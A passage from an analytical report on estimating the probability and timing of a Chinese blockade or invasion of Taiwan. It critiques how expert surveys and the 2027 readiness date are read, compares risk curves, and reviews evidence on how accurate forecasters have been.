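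Kavanagh concludes that the experts did not see an invasion as imminent or likely. The answers support that conclusion, but they don't show that the risk is small. Someone who thinks the chance is 35% could choose "somewhat unlikely", and a 35% chance of an invasion within five years would be the largest factor in almost any forecast of the chip supply.

### An even chance of a crisis

Stares explains that the Council on Foreign Relations uses a "moderate" likelihood to mean an even chance of the event occurring in 2026, which is much higher than the everyday word suggests. The event is "a severe cross-strait crisis" that results from Chinese military, economic and political pressure and draws in the United States and some of China's neighbors.

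A severe crisis can end without a war, as the one in August 2022 did, when China held unprecedented exercises around Taiwan. CSIS calls that confrontation the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis. The Taipei Times (2025) nevertheless reported that the previous year's edition of the survey found a "moderate" likelihood of "a cross-strait war" in 2025. A reader who then looked up the definition of "moderate" would think that American experts saw a 50% chance of war within twelve months.

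The rating is doubtful even as an estimate for a crisis. Respondents placed 28 of the 30 events in the moderate or high category, so the rating barely distinguishes Taiwan from the rest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Great Power Conflict and Development of Nuclear Weapons* also reported an even chance for all the top-ranked events for 2023. Stares's team combined the answers into a score before sorting the events into categories. If half the respondents had rated a crisis highly likely and half improbable, it could have received a middle rating even though no one believed the chance was even.

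The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* describes the chance of a cross-strait crisis as "50 percent" or higher, which makes the result sound stronger. If the chance were 50% every year, at least one severe crisis would be 97% likely within five years. Those odds might be defensible for a loosely defined crisis, but an AI forecaster could not use them as the probability of losing Taiwan's chips.

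### What China could do and what it will do

Experts can believe that China is able to attack Taiwan without expecting it to do so. In the 2023 survey, Lin and colleagues asked whether China currently had the capabilities for three operations. About 90% of the American experts and 62% of the Taiwanese experts agreed, strongly or somewhat, that China could impose a quarantine that substantially reduced Taiwan's trade. The figures were 80% and 60% for a blockade, and 27% and 17% for an amphibious invasion.

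The same experts' other answers show that the 80% is a judgment of China's ability to impose a blockade, not a forecast of one. Lin and colleagues also asked what China would do in the next five years if it wanted to punish Taiwan without immediately forcing unification. Only 23% of the American experts considered a "distant" blockade likely, compared with 51% of the Taiwanese experts, even though the Taiwanese experts thought China less capable of a blockade.

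Every likelihood in that part of the survey depends on an assumption about China's goal. About 80% of each group thought a blockade with heavy use of force would be likely or very likely if Beijing's goal was to force unification immediately, and 77% of the Taiwanese experts thought the same about an invasion. Without that condition, the 77% figure would suggest that about three-quarters of the Taiwanese experts expected an invasion within five years. Lin and colleagues make this mistake easier by stating the condition only in the points beneath a summary heading, which says that a quarantine or blockade is more likely than an invasion in the next five years.

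To get an overall probability from such an answer, a forecaster has to estimate how likely Beijing is to adopt the goal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it decides within five years to force unification immediately, a 70% chance of an invasion if it does, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The probability of an invasion is then 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4.5%. If the chance of that decision is 20% instead, the total rises to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on China's intentions, for which the survey gives no probability.

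The 2022 CSIS survey can be misread in a similar way. More than three-quarters of the experts said that China would invade within six months if Taiwan declared independence. This shows how dangerous the experts thought a declaration would be, but it is little help in estimating the overall chance of an invasion unless Taiwan is likely to declare independence.

### Shares of experts and probabilities

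The 2023 scholars' poll shows most clearly why the share of experts who expect an event differs from its probability. Only 22 of 363 scholars, or 6%, said that China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. When the scholars had to give a probability, the median answer was between 10% and 19%. These results are compatible because someone who gives an event a 15% chance will usually answer "no" to a yes-or-no question about it.

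The share does put some limits on the average probability. Suppose that people say yes whenever they think the chance is above 50% and no otherwise, and call the share who say yes *s*. The average is lowest if everyone who says yes is barely above 50% and everyone else is at zero. It is highest if everyone who says yes is certain and everyone else is at 50%. So:

s/2 ≤ average probability ≤ (1 + s)/2

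The scholars' 6% is consistent with an average probability estimate anywhere from 3% to 53%, and the 70% in the latest Atlantic Council survey is consistent with one from 35% to 85%. These ranges assume that nobody agrees with a statement they consider less likely than not, but some people probably do.

The Atlantic Council's results also show why a change in the share is hard to interpret. Aylward and colleagues describe the rise from 50% to 65% and then 70% as "signaling an increasing likelihood" of a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. They leave out the first survey, from autumn 2022, in which the share was already 70%, so it has not risen over the whole period. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues reported that first result in *Welcome to 2033*, the 50% from a year later in *Welcome to 2034* (2024), and the 65% from late 2024 in *Welcome to 2035* (2025).

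The five-point increase in the last year is too small to mean much. The survey had 357 respondents in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and even random samples of those sizes could easily differ by that much by chance. These samples weren't random. The share who "strongly agree" is better evidence of growing concern, since it rose from 12% in 2022 to 15% in the next two surveys and then to 21%. But it measures how firmly people hold an opinion, and the respondents change from year to year.

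The share of respondents who agree can also change a lot when their beliefs barely change. If a fifth of them raised their estimates from 48% to 52%, the share who agree would rise by 20 points, but the average estimate would rise by less than one point.

Subgroup results are also easy to misread. In the 2022 survey, 88% of government employees expected China to use force, which Aylward and colleagues describe as near certainty. Government employees made up 16% of the 167 respondents, or about 26 people, so the figure represents roughly 23 people and doesn't show that any of them was nearly certain.

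News reports often present the majority view in an expert survey as a prediction. The Hill's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait likely in 2024, experts say* is a fair headline for the 2023 CSIS survey, because 67% of the American experts and 57% of the Taiwanese experts considered a crisis likely. But reporting a 67% chance of a crisis would be wrong, because the share would be the same whether those American experts put the chance at 55% or 95%.

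Some questions measure only whether opinion is changing. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2022) tried to reach every scholar of international relations in the United States. Of the 866 who replied, 46.2% thought China "no more or less likely" to use force against Taiwan in the next year, Taiwan News reported. Scholars could give that answer whether they had always put the chance at 1% or at 40%. More usefully, William & Mary's *Does Ukraine Offer Lessons for Taiwan?* reports from the same research project that more than 70% did not believe that China would use force within a year.

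The 2023 scholars' poll gave a yearly risk of 10–19%, which is hard to believe as a long-run rate because it would imply a 65–88% chance of force within ten years. It is also at least five times the 2% a year implied by RAND's forecasters, although "force" could include an incident at sea that RAND's question would exclude. The scholars apparently chose among ten-point ranges, so the poll could not distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 9%. Nobody was going to score their answers for accuracy, so a respondent who thought the risk was low but worth taking seriously had little reason to choose the lowest range.

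### Rising capability, but no forecast of war

In von Sydow's review of forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023, the most frequently cited reason for concern is the growth of China's military. In 2016, the scholars Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich wrote that China still could not blockade Taiwan. By the end of 2023, 80% of the American experts in the CSIS survey thought it could.

Most of the experts von Sydow reviewed did not predict a war. In 2013, Richard Bush called the use of force the least likely of the negative scenarios he considered. In 2021, after the tone of the debate had become more urgent, Linda Jakobson still called military conflict "highly unlikely". Von Sydow concludes that experts agree that China could credibly start a conflict but do not agree that it will. They disagree most about China's intentions, so an expert's view of Xi Jinping can determine whether that expert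 sees the risk as low or rising sharply.

That disagreement remained in March 2026, when Brookings (2026) summarized the views of five authors. Several saw a long campaign to wear down Taiwan's will to resist, while others argued that China was preparing and planning to seize the island by force. Those who saw a greater risk also recommended larger changes in American policy. Their risk assessments may have led to their recommendations, but authors who already favored a major change would also have had a reason to emphasize the risk.

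The experts agree much more about the form that a conflict would take. Every author in von Sydow's review who compared the two thought a blockade more likely than an invasion. This is partly because von Sydow treats a blockade as part of every invasion scenario, so a blockade can't be less likely than an invasion. Forecasters need the probability of a blockade that does not lead to an invasion. CSIS's question about force "short of invasion" comes closer to measuring this, and 52% of its respondents considered such force likely or very likely, compared with 9% for an invasion.

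But that question covered any deliberate escalation, with a blockade as an example. An expert could have answered "very likely" while thinking of a missile strike or the seizure of a small island. CSIS's conclusion that a blockade is more likely than not within ten years therefore goes beyond what the experts said. The surveys support the ranking of the two forms better than they support any particular probability for a blockade.

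The lack of a base rate, von Sydow's main criticism of the forecasts, also affects expert surveys, because experts without a common starting point may rely on recent events. In the Atlantic Council's surveys, the share fell from 70% in autumn 2022, a few months after China's exercises around Taiwan, to 50% a year later. Aylward and colleagues suggest that Russia's difficulties in Ukraine and China's economic troubles may have changed experts' minds, but fading memories of the exercises would explain the drop just as well.

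The works in the review also focus on military strength and political attitudes, with little on the economic and diplomatic damage China would have to consider. Von Sydow found English-language forecasts from the United States and Chinese-language ones from Taiwan, but none from mainland China, where the decision would be made.

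## What the 2027 readiness date does and does not show

Many warnings about Taiwan mention 2027, the year by which US officials say Xi Jinping told China's military to be able to take the island. The date gives some idea of when China might be able to invade successfully. The probability of an attack also depends on whether China's leaders would use that ability, and whether they would have a reason to use it in 2027 instead of later.

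### Where the date comes from

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on March 9, 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, agreed with Senator Dan Sullivan that a $4.6 billion program to strengthen deterrence in the region needed full funding. Sullivan then listed Beijing's recent conduct, from the crackdown in Hong Kong to the border conflict with India, and asked how it affected Davidson's "timeline" for a possible conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to the committee's transcript, Davidson replied that he worried China was speeding up its plan to supplant American leadership by 2050. He said that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions before then, and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

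In that answer, Davidson did not mention an invasion, an order from Xi or the year 2027, and he gave no probability. Others added six years to 2021 to get 2027 and called the period the "Davidson window". Taken literally, the window closes on March 9, 2027, which leaves out most of that year.

Some later mentions of 2027 concern American plans. General Ronald Clark, who was Davidson's chief of staff and helped prepare the testimony, now commands the US Army in the Pacific. According to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), he confirmed in October 2026 that his command was still working toward 2027, but said the year was a deadline for military preparedness, not a forecast of war.

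In February 2023, two years after Davidson's testimony, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had told the People's Liberation Army to "be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion". Burns immediately added that this did not mean China would attack in 2027, as Urmas Hõbepappel of the Estonian think tank ICDS points out. The intelligence remains secret and China has never publicly confirmed the order, so outsiders can't tell whether Xi gave a specific instruction about an invasion or set a broader goal that American analysts interpreted that way.

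Readiness is also a matter of degree. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, judged in *Dangerous Period for Cross Strait Deterrence* (2021) that the Chinese military already had, or was close to having, an initial ability to invade, which its leaders could use at high risk. If so, the order was meant to improve the odds of success. Altman (2026) reported in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who holds Davidson's old command, made a similar point on December 5, 2026. Paparo said that China had always been ready for a "war of necessity" and was now trying to become ready for a "war of choice". He expects any declaration of readiness to be mostly political.

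### What the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies concluded

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) publishes a yearly report on China's military. The newest, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists three Chinese goals for 2027: "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields, and "strategic deterrence and control" against other countries in the region. In plainer terms, the department says, China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

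The restatement is stronger than some of the department's other findings. The Taipei Times (2025) reported from the same document that China's leaders see their forces as improving but remain uncertain whether they could seize Taiwan while also countering the United States. *Risky Taiwan Assault By China May Be More Likely, Pentagon Says* (Trimble) reports that the department thinks a landing may be growing more attractive to them despite the risk of failure. A year earlier, *Corruption may slow China's ability to one day invade Taiwan, DOD says* (Robertson, 2024) reported the department's warning that corruption might slow China's progress toward being able to invade.

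US intelligence agencies concluded in their yearly threat assessment of March 18, 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026). Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) compared this "measured tone" with the Pentagon's talk of taking Taiwan by "brute force". The two positions are compatible because the Pentagon was describing what China wants to be able to do, while the agencies were describing what it plans to do.

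The Washington Examiner's headline infers a low probability of conflict from the absence of a plan. The inference is reasonable, but a government without a plan in March can adopt one in September, and a crisis could start a war that nobody had planned. The assessment contradicts "a widespread interpretation" of Burns's remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), but it is consistent with the caveat that Burns himself gave. Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, finds none of the assessment's main judgments about Taiwan particularly surprising. Only forecasters who had been treating 2027 as the planned date of an attack should therefore need to revise their estimates much.

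### What US officials expect before and after Taiwan's 2028 election

The most useful recent evidence on timing is an October 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, partly because Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's January 2028 election. Reuters spoke to two current US officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter, who blamed the anti-corruption campaign for delays in China's military preparations. Officials also said that Xi had not withdrawn the 2027 goal.

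The same people expect the danger to grow after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term. They are most concerned about the reelection of President Lai Ching-te. "If that happens, I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty," one official said. In December, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also said that the threat "might get delayed" but that China could "launch something major" after the elections, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026).

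The views of four anonymous people are weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and none of the four gave probabilities. But they did judge likelihood, which the March assessment mostly avoided, and their reasons can be checked against events. They agreed less about the November 2028 US presidential election. Three thought Beijing might want to see that result too, which would push the decision toward 2029, while one official thought the election mattered less than it once had.

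A victory for the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, could reduce the danger. Its leader, Cheng Li-wun, favors closer ties with the mainland. Hõbepappel argues that if she became president, Xi might begin to hope for peaceful unification and postpone any invasion for as long as she cooperated. In March 2026 she had not yet won her party's nomination. Her position could also lose her votes, since only 2.5% of Taiwan's people identify as solely Chinese, while 62% identify as primarily Taiwanese and 32% as both.

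President Trump has also said that Xi told him China would not invade while Trump was in office. If Xi kept his word, there would be no attack before January 2029. But Xi could break a private assurance with few consequences, so it deserves much less weight than the state of China's forces.

### The case for a dangerous 2027

China's military build-up is the best evidence that the risk is rising. Paparo said that in the past 18 months China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighter aircraft and 800 ballistic missiles. It now has over 1,200 satellites, up from 274 in 2021. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. These totals include forces for many purposes, but some of the growth is specific to Taiwan.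 According to an analyst cited in Focus Taiwan's *New report shows PLA prioritizing joint island-landing capabilities* (2026), the 2026 report from Taiwan's defense ministry put more emphasis on China's efforts to improve its landing capabilities than the previous one did. China has also practiced using commercial ferries that could carry troops and vehicles across the strait.

American officials disagree about the exercises. Paparo said China's training this year was its largest ever, surpassing last year's record. The official who spoke to Reuters said the exercises were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in earlier years, and that activity had only partly recovered in 2026. They may have been counting different things, such as all Chinese training in one case and only the drills around Taiwan in the other. Either way, the ships and trained crews will still be there in 2028, so the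 build-up supports a higher estimate of risk from now on but gives China no reason to attack in 2027 in particular.

In *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, Moore lists 13 indicators that Xi might consider in deciding when to act. The military's need for more time and the struggling economy favor waiting, while the other 11 favor acting sooner. Moore concludes that an invasion is "more likely than not" before the Communist Party congress of October 2027, where Xi may seek a fourth term.

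The 11 indicators overlap and amount to about six separate arguments. Two are about Taiwan's drift away from China, two about semiconductors, two about American support for Taiwan, two about hypersonic missiles, and two about the hostility between Washington and Beijing. The last is China's aging population, which Moore concedes may matter little for the next few years.

The larger problem is that an indicator can favor acting sooner without making an attack likely. Moore's conclusion combines two probabilities:

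P(invasion before October 2027) = P(invasion within ten years) × P(before October 2027, given an invasion within ten years)

Moore's indicators bear mainly on the second factor, the share of the invasion risk that falls before the congress. If a forecaster gives an invasion within ten years a 20% chance and Moore persuades them that 60% of that risk falls before the congress, they should put the chance of an invasion before the congress at 12%. That figure can't exceed 50% unless the ten-year chance does too, even if any invasion would come before the congress. Moore supports a high ten-year chance mainly by citing China's "sacred commitment" to reunification, but China has had that commitment since 1949 without attempting a landing on the main island.

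Some of Moore's indicators have also changed. He based his article on a 2023 talk and updated it after Trump returned to office. He expected American support for Taiwan to keep growing and relations with China to stay poor. Since then, Trump has held back an arms package of about $14 billion, calling it a "negotiating chip", and the Department of War has described relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years.

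Other analysts see that change as a reason for China to act soon. Re:Russia's *Trump's Window* (2026) summarizes an argument by Yun Sun of the Stimson Center that China may never again find Washington so reluctant to get involved. Moore and Sun can both be right if American support is weak now and will be stronger later. But if strong support and weak support both count as reasons to attack soon, the argument is hard to test. Sun suggested that a serious escalation could come as early as 2026, partly because the congressional elections in November might weaken Trump. The elections have passed without an attack, but that is little evidence against a warning without a probability.

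Moore's point about semiconductors could support a later date just as well. He argues that Taiwan's chip factories are most valuable now, because newer plants abroad will reduce their importance within two or three years. But China also depends on Taiwanese chips, which Richard Cronin of the Stimson Center considers one of the main restraints on an attack. That restraint will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. China would gain the factories only if they survived the fighting and their engineers cooperated, which Moore admits is uncertain.

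Another common argument concerns Xi himself. He is 73, and taking Taiwan would secure his place in Chinese history. Moore thinks it would also silence his critics before the congress. But a failed invasion could end his rule, and even a successful one might still be going on when the delegates met. After the purges of the past few years, Xi doesn't obviously need a war to win another term. His age will matter more in 2030 than it does now, so this argument too supports a risk that continues past 2027.

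### The case against a dangerous 2027

The purges are the most concrete obstacle. In January 2026 the party accused its highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, of serious violations of discipline and removed Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. This left only two members on the seven-seat Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who leads the military's anti-corruption work.

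*China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that there were still only two members after the party expelled 33 people on October 29. Around the same time, party leaders promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Lower down, new generals had taken over key commands by August, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

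Hõbepappel expects the party to choose a full commission at the congress in late 2027, and thinks the new members will need a few years to put Xi's policies into practice. The military has also not adopted a new system of joint training, which he considers necessary for a blockade or a landing. On that view, China will be ready closer to 2030 than 2027.

Others think that the purges leave the timetable unchanged. According to Re:Russia, the analyst Tristan Tang believes Xi removed Zhang Youxia and Liu because they treated the 2027 order as a slogan. Their replacements are more likely to obey it, and perhaps less likely to warn Xi that an invasion would fail. Moore makes a related point about autocrats who hear only what they want to hear. These views differ less than they seem to, because the new commanders' inexperience reduces China's ability to invade now, but their loyalty may make an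 invasion more likely once they have gained experience.

China could go to war even if its military is unprepared. Hõbepappel gives two examples: in 1950 Mao Zedong sent light infantry against much stronger American forces in Korea, and in 1962 China fought India just after a devastating famine. In both cases, China's leaders saw an immediate threat to the country's security. They could see a declaration of independence by Taiwan the same way in any year, so some risk of war remains in 2027 however poorly the rebuilding goes.

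China also appears to have become more cautious after watching other countries' wars. The official who spoke to Reuters said Beijing had learned from Ukraine and Iran that it must win quickly or risk getting stuck in a long conflict. That raises the standard its forces have to meet, and the official thought "way too many pieces" were still missing. The Iran war also depleted American missile stocks, but Paparo doesn't think this has made China harder to deter, because the United States kept most of its anti-ship weapons, which matter most in a war over Taiwan. He has a reason to play down any weakness, but the distinction between types of weapon is sound.

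China has less reason to risk an invasion if it can make progress through other forms of pressure. The Asia Society argues that China can already influence Taiwan through political subversion, threats of an ultimatum or an economic blockade. A forecaster who lowers the probability of an invasion for this reason should consider raising the probabilities of a quarantine and a blockade. The pressure could also fail, and another DPP victory would be a sign that it had.

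Some skeptics think the scenario is exaggerated. The Stimson Center (2025) compares it to the Fulda Gap, the corridor in Germany through which American planners expected a Soviet attack that never came. The comparison is a good warning against mistaking a planning scenario for a forecast. It doesn't show that the risk of a Soviet attack was negligible, because American preparations may have helped to deter one.

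Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, finds heavy investment in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, hard to reconcile with an imminent war. The projects include an airport three kilometers from Kinmen and new high-speed railways. The investment is weak evidence, because provincial officials and private investors would probably not know of a secret plan to invade, and an army could also use the airport and railways.

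### Readiness as a step, not a spike

Paparo's distinction between a war of necessity and a war of choice suggests a simple way to use the readiness date. Let *n* be the yearly chance of a war that Beijing feels forced to fight. Let *w* be the chance that its leaders would choose to invade in a given year if they were confident of winning, and *r* the chance that they are confident. Leaving aside the small overlap:

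yearly risk = n + w × r

Suppose that *n* is 0.5%, *w* is 4% and *r* is 25%. The yearly risk is then 0.5% + (4% × 25%), or 1.5%. If the military meets its goal and *r* doubles to 50%, the risk rises to 2.5% and stays there in 2028 and 2029, because the military still has its forces after the deadline. In practice the risk would rise gradually, since readiness comes gradually and Xi's confidence may grow faster or slower than readiness does.

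A spike in 2027 requires *w* to be unusually high that year and fall afterward. Moore and Sun in effect argue for this when they describe closing windows. The officials who spoke to Reuters instead expect *w* to be low until the election and higher afterward if the DPP wins. If *w* doubled to 8% while *r* was 50%, the risk would be 4.5%, so in this example the political change adds twice as much to the risk as the military one.

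### Two possible risk curves

The table compares a curve that peaks in 2027 with one that rises after Taiwan's election. The numbers are invented, and both curves have the same five-year total.

| Year | Peak in 2027: yearly risk | Total so far | Rise after the election: yearly risk | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 3% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 2029 | 2% | 10.6% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
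| 2030 | 1.5% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 10.1% |
| 2031 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 13.3% |

The choice between the curve that peaks in 2027 and the rising curve hardly matters for a forecast that runs to the end of 2031. For an AI forecast that ends in 2028, the curve with the peak gives two and a half times the risk that the rising one does. Anyone who relaxes after a peaceful 2027 is assuming that the peak was real. The chance of an invasion in the following four years would be 7.8% on the curve with the peak and 12.4% on the rising one.

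The rising curve fits the current evidence better. The military commission is mostly empty, Beijing has a reason to wait for the election, and most of the arguments for urgency apply equally to later years. A forecaster might give the rising curve, under which the 2027 risk is 1%, a probability of 80%, and the peak, under which it is 6%, a probability of 20%. The overall risk for 2027 is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%.

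The 3.5% for the later years is an average. If the DPP has a 55% chance of winning, and the yearly risk afterward would be 5% if it wins and 1.5% if it loses, the average is 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1.5, or about 3.4%. In January 2028 the forecaster should replace the average with the figure that matches the election result.

A year without an invasion would barely help a forecaster choose between the curves. The chance of getting through 2027 without one is 94% on the curve with the peak and 99% on the other. A forecaster who gave each curve 50% at the start of the year would still give the one with the peak 0.94/(0.94 + 0.99), or 48.7%, at the end. Signs of preparation, or their absence, would be more informative.

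The peak would become more plausible if Xi filled the commission well before the congress and the military then rehearsed a full-scale landing with civilian ferries. A sharp drop in American support would also point to an earlier attack, because Beijing might expect the next president to restore it. The Asia Society suggests watching for canceled arms sales or a statement by Trump that Taiwan is part of China's territory.

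Changes in official language are harder to interpret. The Asia Society would treat the removal of "peaceful" from "peaceful reunification" as a sign of impatience, but the Department of War found that the phrase had appeared in only one of the Chinese government's last five yearly work reports. China did not invade in any of those years. A new policy paper announcing that time for a peaceful solution was running out would be stronger evidence. In late September 2026, Xi still spoke of peaceful development across the strait.

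China's oil reserves are also ambiguous evidence. By 2023 China had enough to replace 100 to 120 days of imports, according to an estimate that Re:Russia cites, and it has continued to add to them. A country might stockpile oil because it expected a blockade or sanctions in 2027, because it feared them in 2032, or because oil was cheap.

The rising curve would be more plausible if most of the commission's seats stayed empty until the congress, and the new commanders then spent 2028 on joint training. In that case, Lai's reelection would be the clearest reason to raise the estimates for the following years. A Kuomintang victory would lower them, and the five-year total would fall below 13% on either curve.

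## How accurate such forecasts have been

The evidence on the accuracy of Taiwan war forecasts comes from how experts, officials, volunteer forecasters and traders have done on other questions, because nobody can test the forecasts against earlier Taiwan wars. These groups can usually tell likely events from unlikely ones. They are much worse at predicting when a surprise attack will come, and specialists have done no better than other educated people at predicting which borders will change.

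### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score: the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. A 5% forecast can earn only two scores:

- If the event doesn't happen: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025
- If the event happens: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

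Neither score shows whether 5% was the right number. If nothing happens, a forecaster who said 5% scores better than one who said 10% and worse than one who said 0%, even if the true risk was 10%. Averaging over many forecasts reduces the role of luck, but rare events require a great many, and Taiwan is a single case. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events. The chance that none of them happens is 36% if the forecasts are right, and still 12% if the true chance of each is 10%.

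The Brier score also gives a light penalty to forecasters who miss a disaster. If China invaded, a 1% forecast would score 0.98 and a 10% forecast 0.81, although the second gave invasion ten times the probability. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts more clearly, at 4.6 and 2.3. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for catastrophic risks for that reason.

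Many old forecasts didn't include a probability that can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1980, which said the world's population would grow by 55% to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast gave no margin of error, so it's unclear whether it should count as accurate. Most public warnings about Taiwan also lack a probability or margin of error.

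### Experts on changing borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasters in the late twentieth century. He asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of events one, three and five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. The specialists struggled to beat people from other fields even on their own subjects. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But Tetlock and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the specialists did, and that the results don't support the popular claim that they were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

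A small additional part of the project is more relevant to Taiwan. In 1997, 34 people estimated the chance that particular borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years, whether by secession, force or negotiation. Nine of them had written about such conflicts. The 40 questions covered disputes that an attentive news reader could take seriously, including those between Russia and Ukraine and between China and Taiwan. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

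| Years ahead | Share of borders that changed | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Brier score for always predicting "no change" | Specialists' average forecast for borders that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 28% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 37% |
| 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 37% |

Specialists and other participants both beat the rule of always predicting "no change", so they had some foresight. Specialists gave the borders that changed within five years an average chance of 28%, and those that stayed the same 3%, but they were no more accurate than the other participants. Expertise did help with nuclear proliferation, where specialists had an average Brier score of 0.03 against 0.06 for everyone else (lower is better). The reasons behind a China specialist's probability for Taiwan therefore deserve more attention than the number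 itself.

The specialists' five-year forecasts of border changes averaged about 4 percentage points below the actual rate, and the other participants' were about 3 points too low. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to err in the other direction, by exaggerating the dangers that make their own field important.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study has serious limits. Participants answered quickly and could choose only multiples of 10%. Anyone who thought the chance was 4% had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The scale was too coarse for the range in which most Taiwan forecasts fall.

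The outcomes can still provide a rough base rate, which forecasts of a Taiwan conflict have lacked. If 10% of plausible border disputes led to border changes within five years and 23% within 25, the yearly rates are 1 − 0.90^(1/5), or 2.1%, and 1 − 0.77^(1/25), or 1.0%. The researchers chose the disputes in 1997, before they knew the outcomes, so hindsight didn't inflate the rates. But the changes include secessions such as Sudan's and wars between neighbors with a land border. A landing across a defended strait is much harder, and a blockade that left the border unchanged wouldn't count. A forecaster can reasonably start with a yearly risk of 1–2% and adjust it for China's military growth.

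Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all over 25 years. Individual errors partly cancel out, so a forecaster should prefer the average of several independent estimates to the single estimate that sounds most authoritative.

### Volunteers and officials

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which more than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world politics. It identified the unusually accurate people now known as superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best participants scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

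Participants as a whole were still somewhat overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports that when they gave an outcome a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. Friedman's own research shows that officials did much worse. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced military courses. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, most about current facts and some about the future, for a total of 63,130 assessments.

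Statements that the officials rated at 90% were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.250. They were more overconfident about the future than about the present. In a randomized trial, two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

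These were quick answers to a survey. Careful analysis can instead be underconfident, as it was in a study Friedman cites of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. His survey results are therefore better evidence about an admiral's gut feeling than about a formal intelligence assessment.

Friedman advises treating the chance of an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than 10%. This may suit a survey in which a third of the statements rated at 10% were true, but it would make a Taiwan forecast far too high. A yearly invasion risk of 40% would have implied a 92% chance of an invasion within the past five years. Overconfidence is a reason to move a forecast toward the base rate, which for a war is far below 50%.

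In another experiment, Friedman asked officials to estimate the probability that a statement was true, randomly giving some the statement and others its opposite. For example, some were told that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Forecasters asked "Will China invade Taiwan?" are prone to the same mistake. Asking them to divide 100% among peace, a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion should reduce it.

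### What market prices have been worth

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that every prediction-market forecast of the national US presidential race was more accurate than every model based on polls. Accuracy was worse in the thinly traded markets on individual House districts, which resemble many of the Taiwan contracts more closely. Unlike a war, an election also has a fixed date, is polled constantly and is certain to produce a winner.

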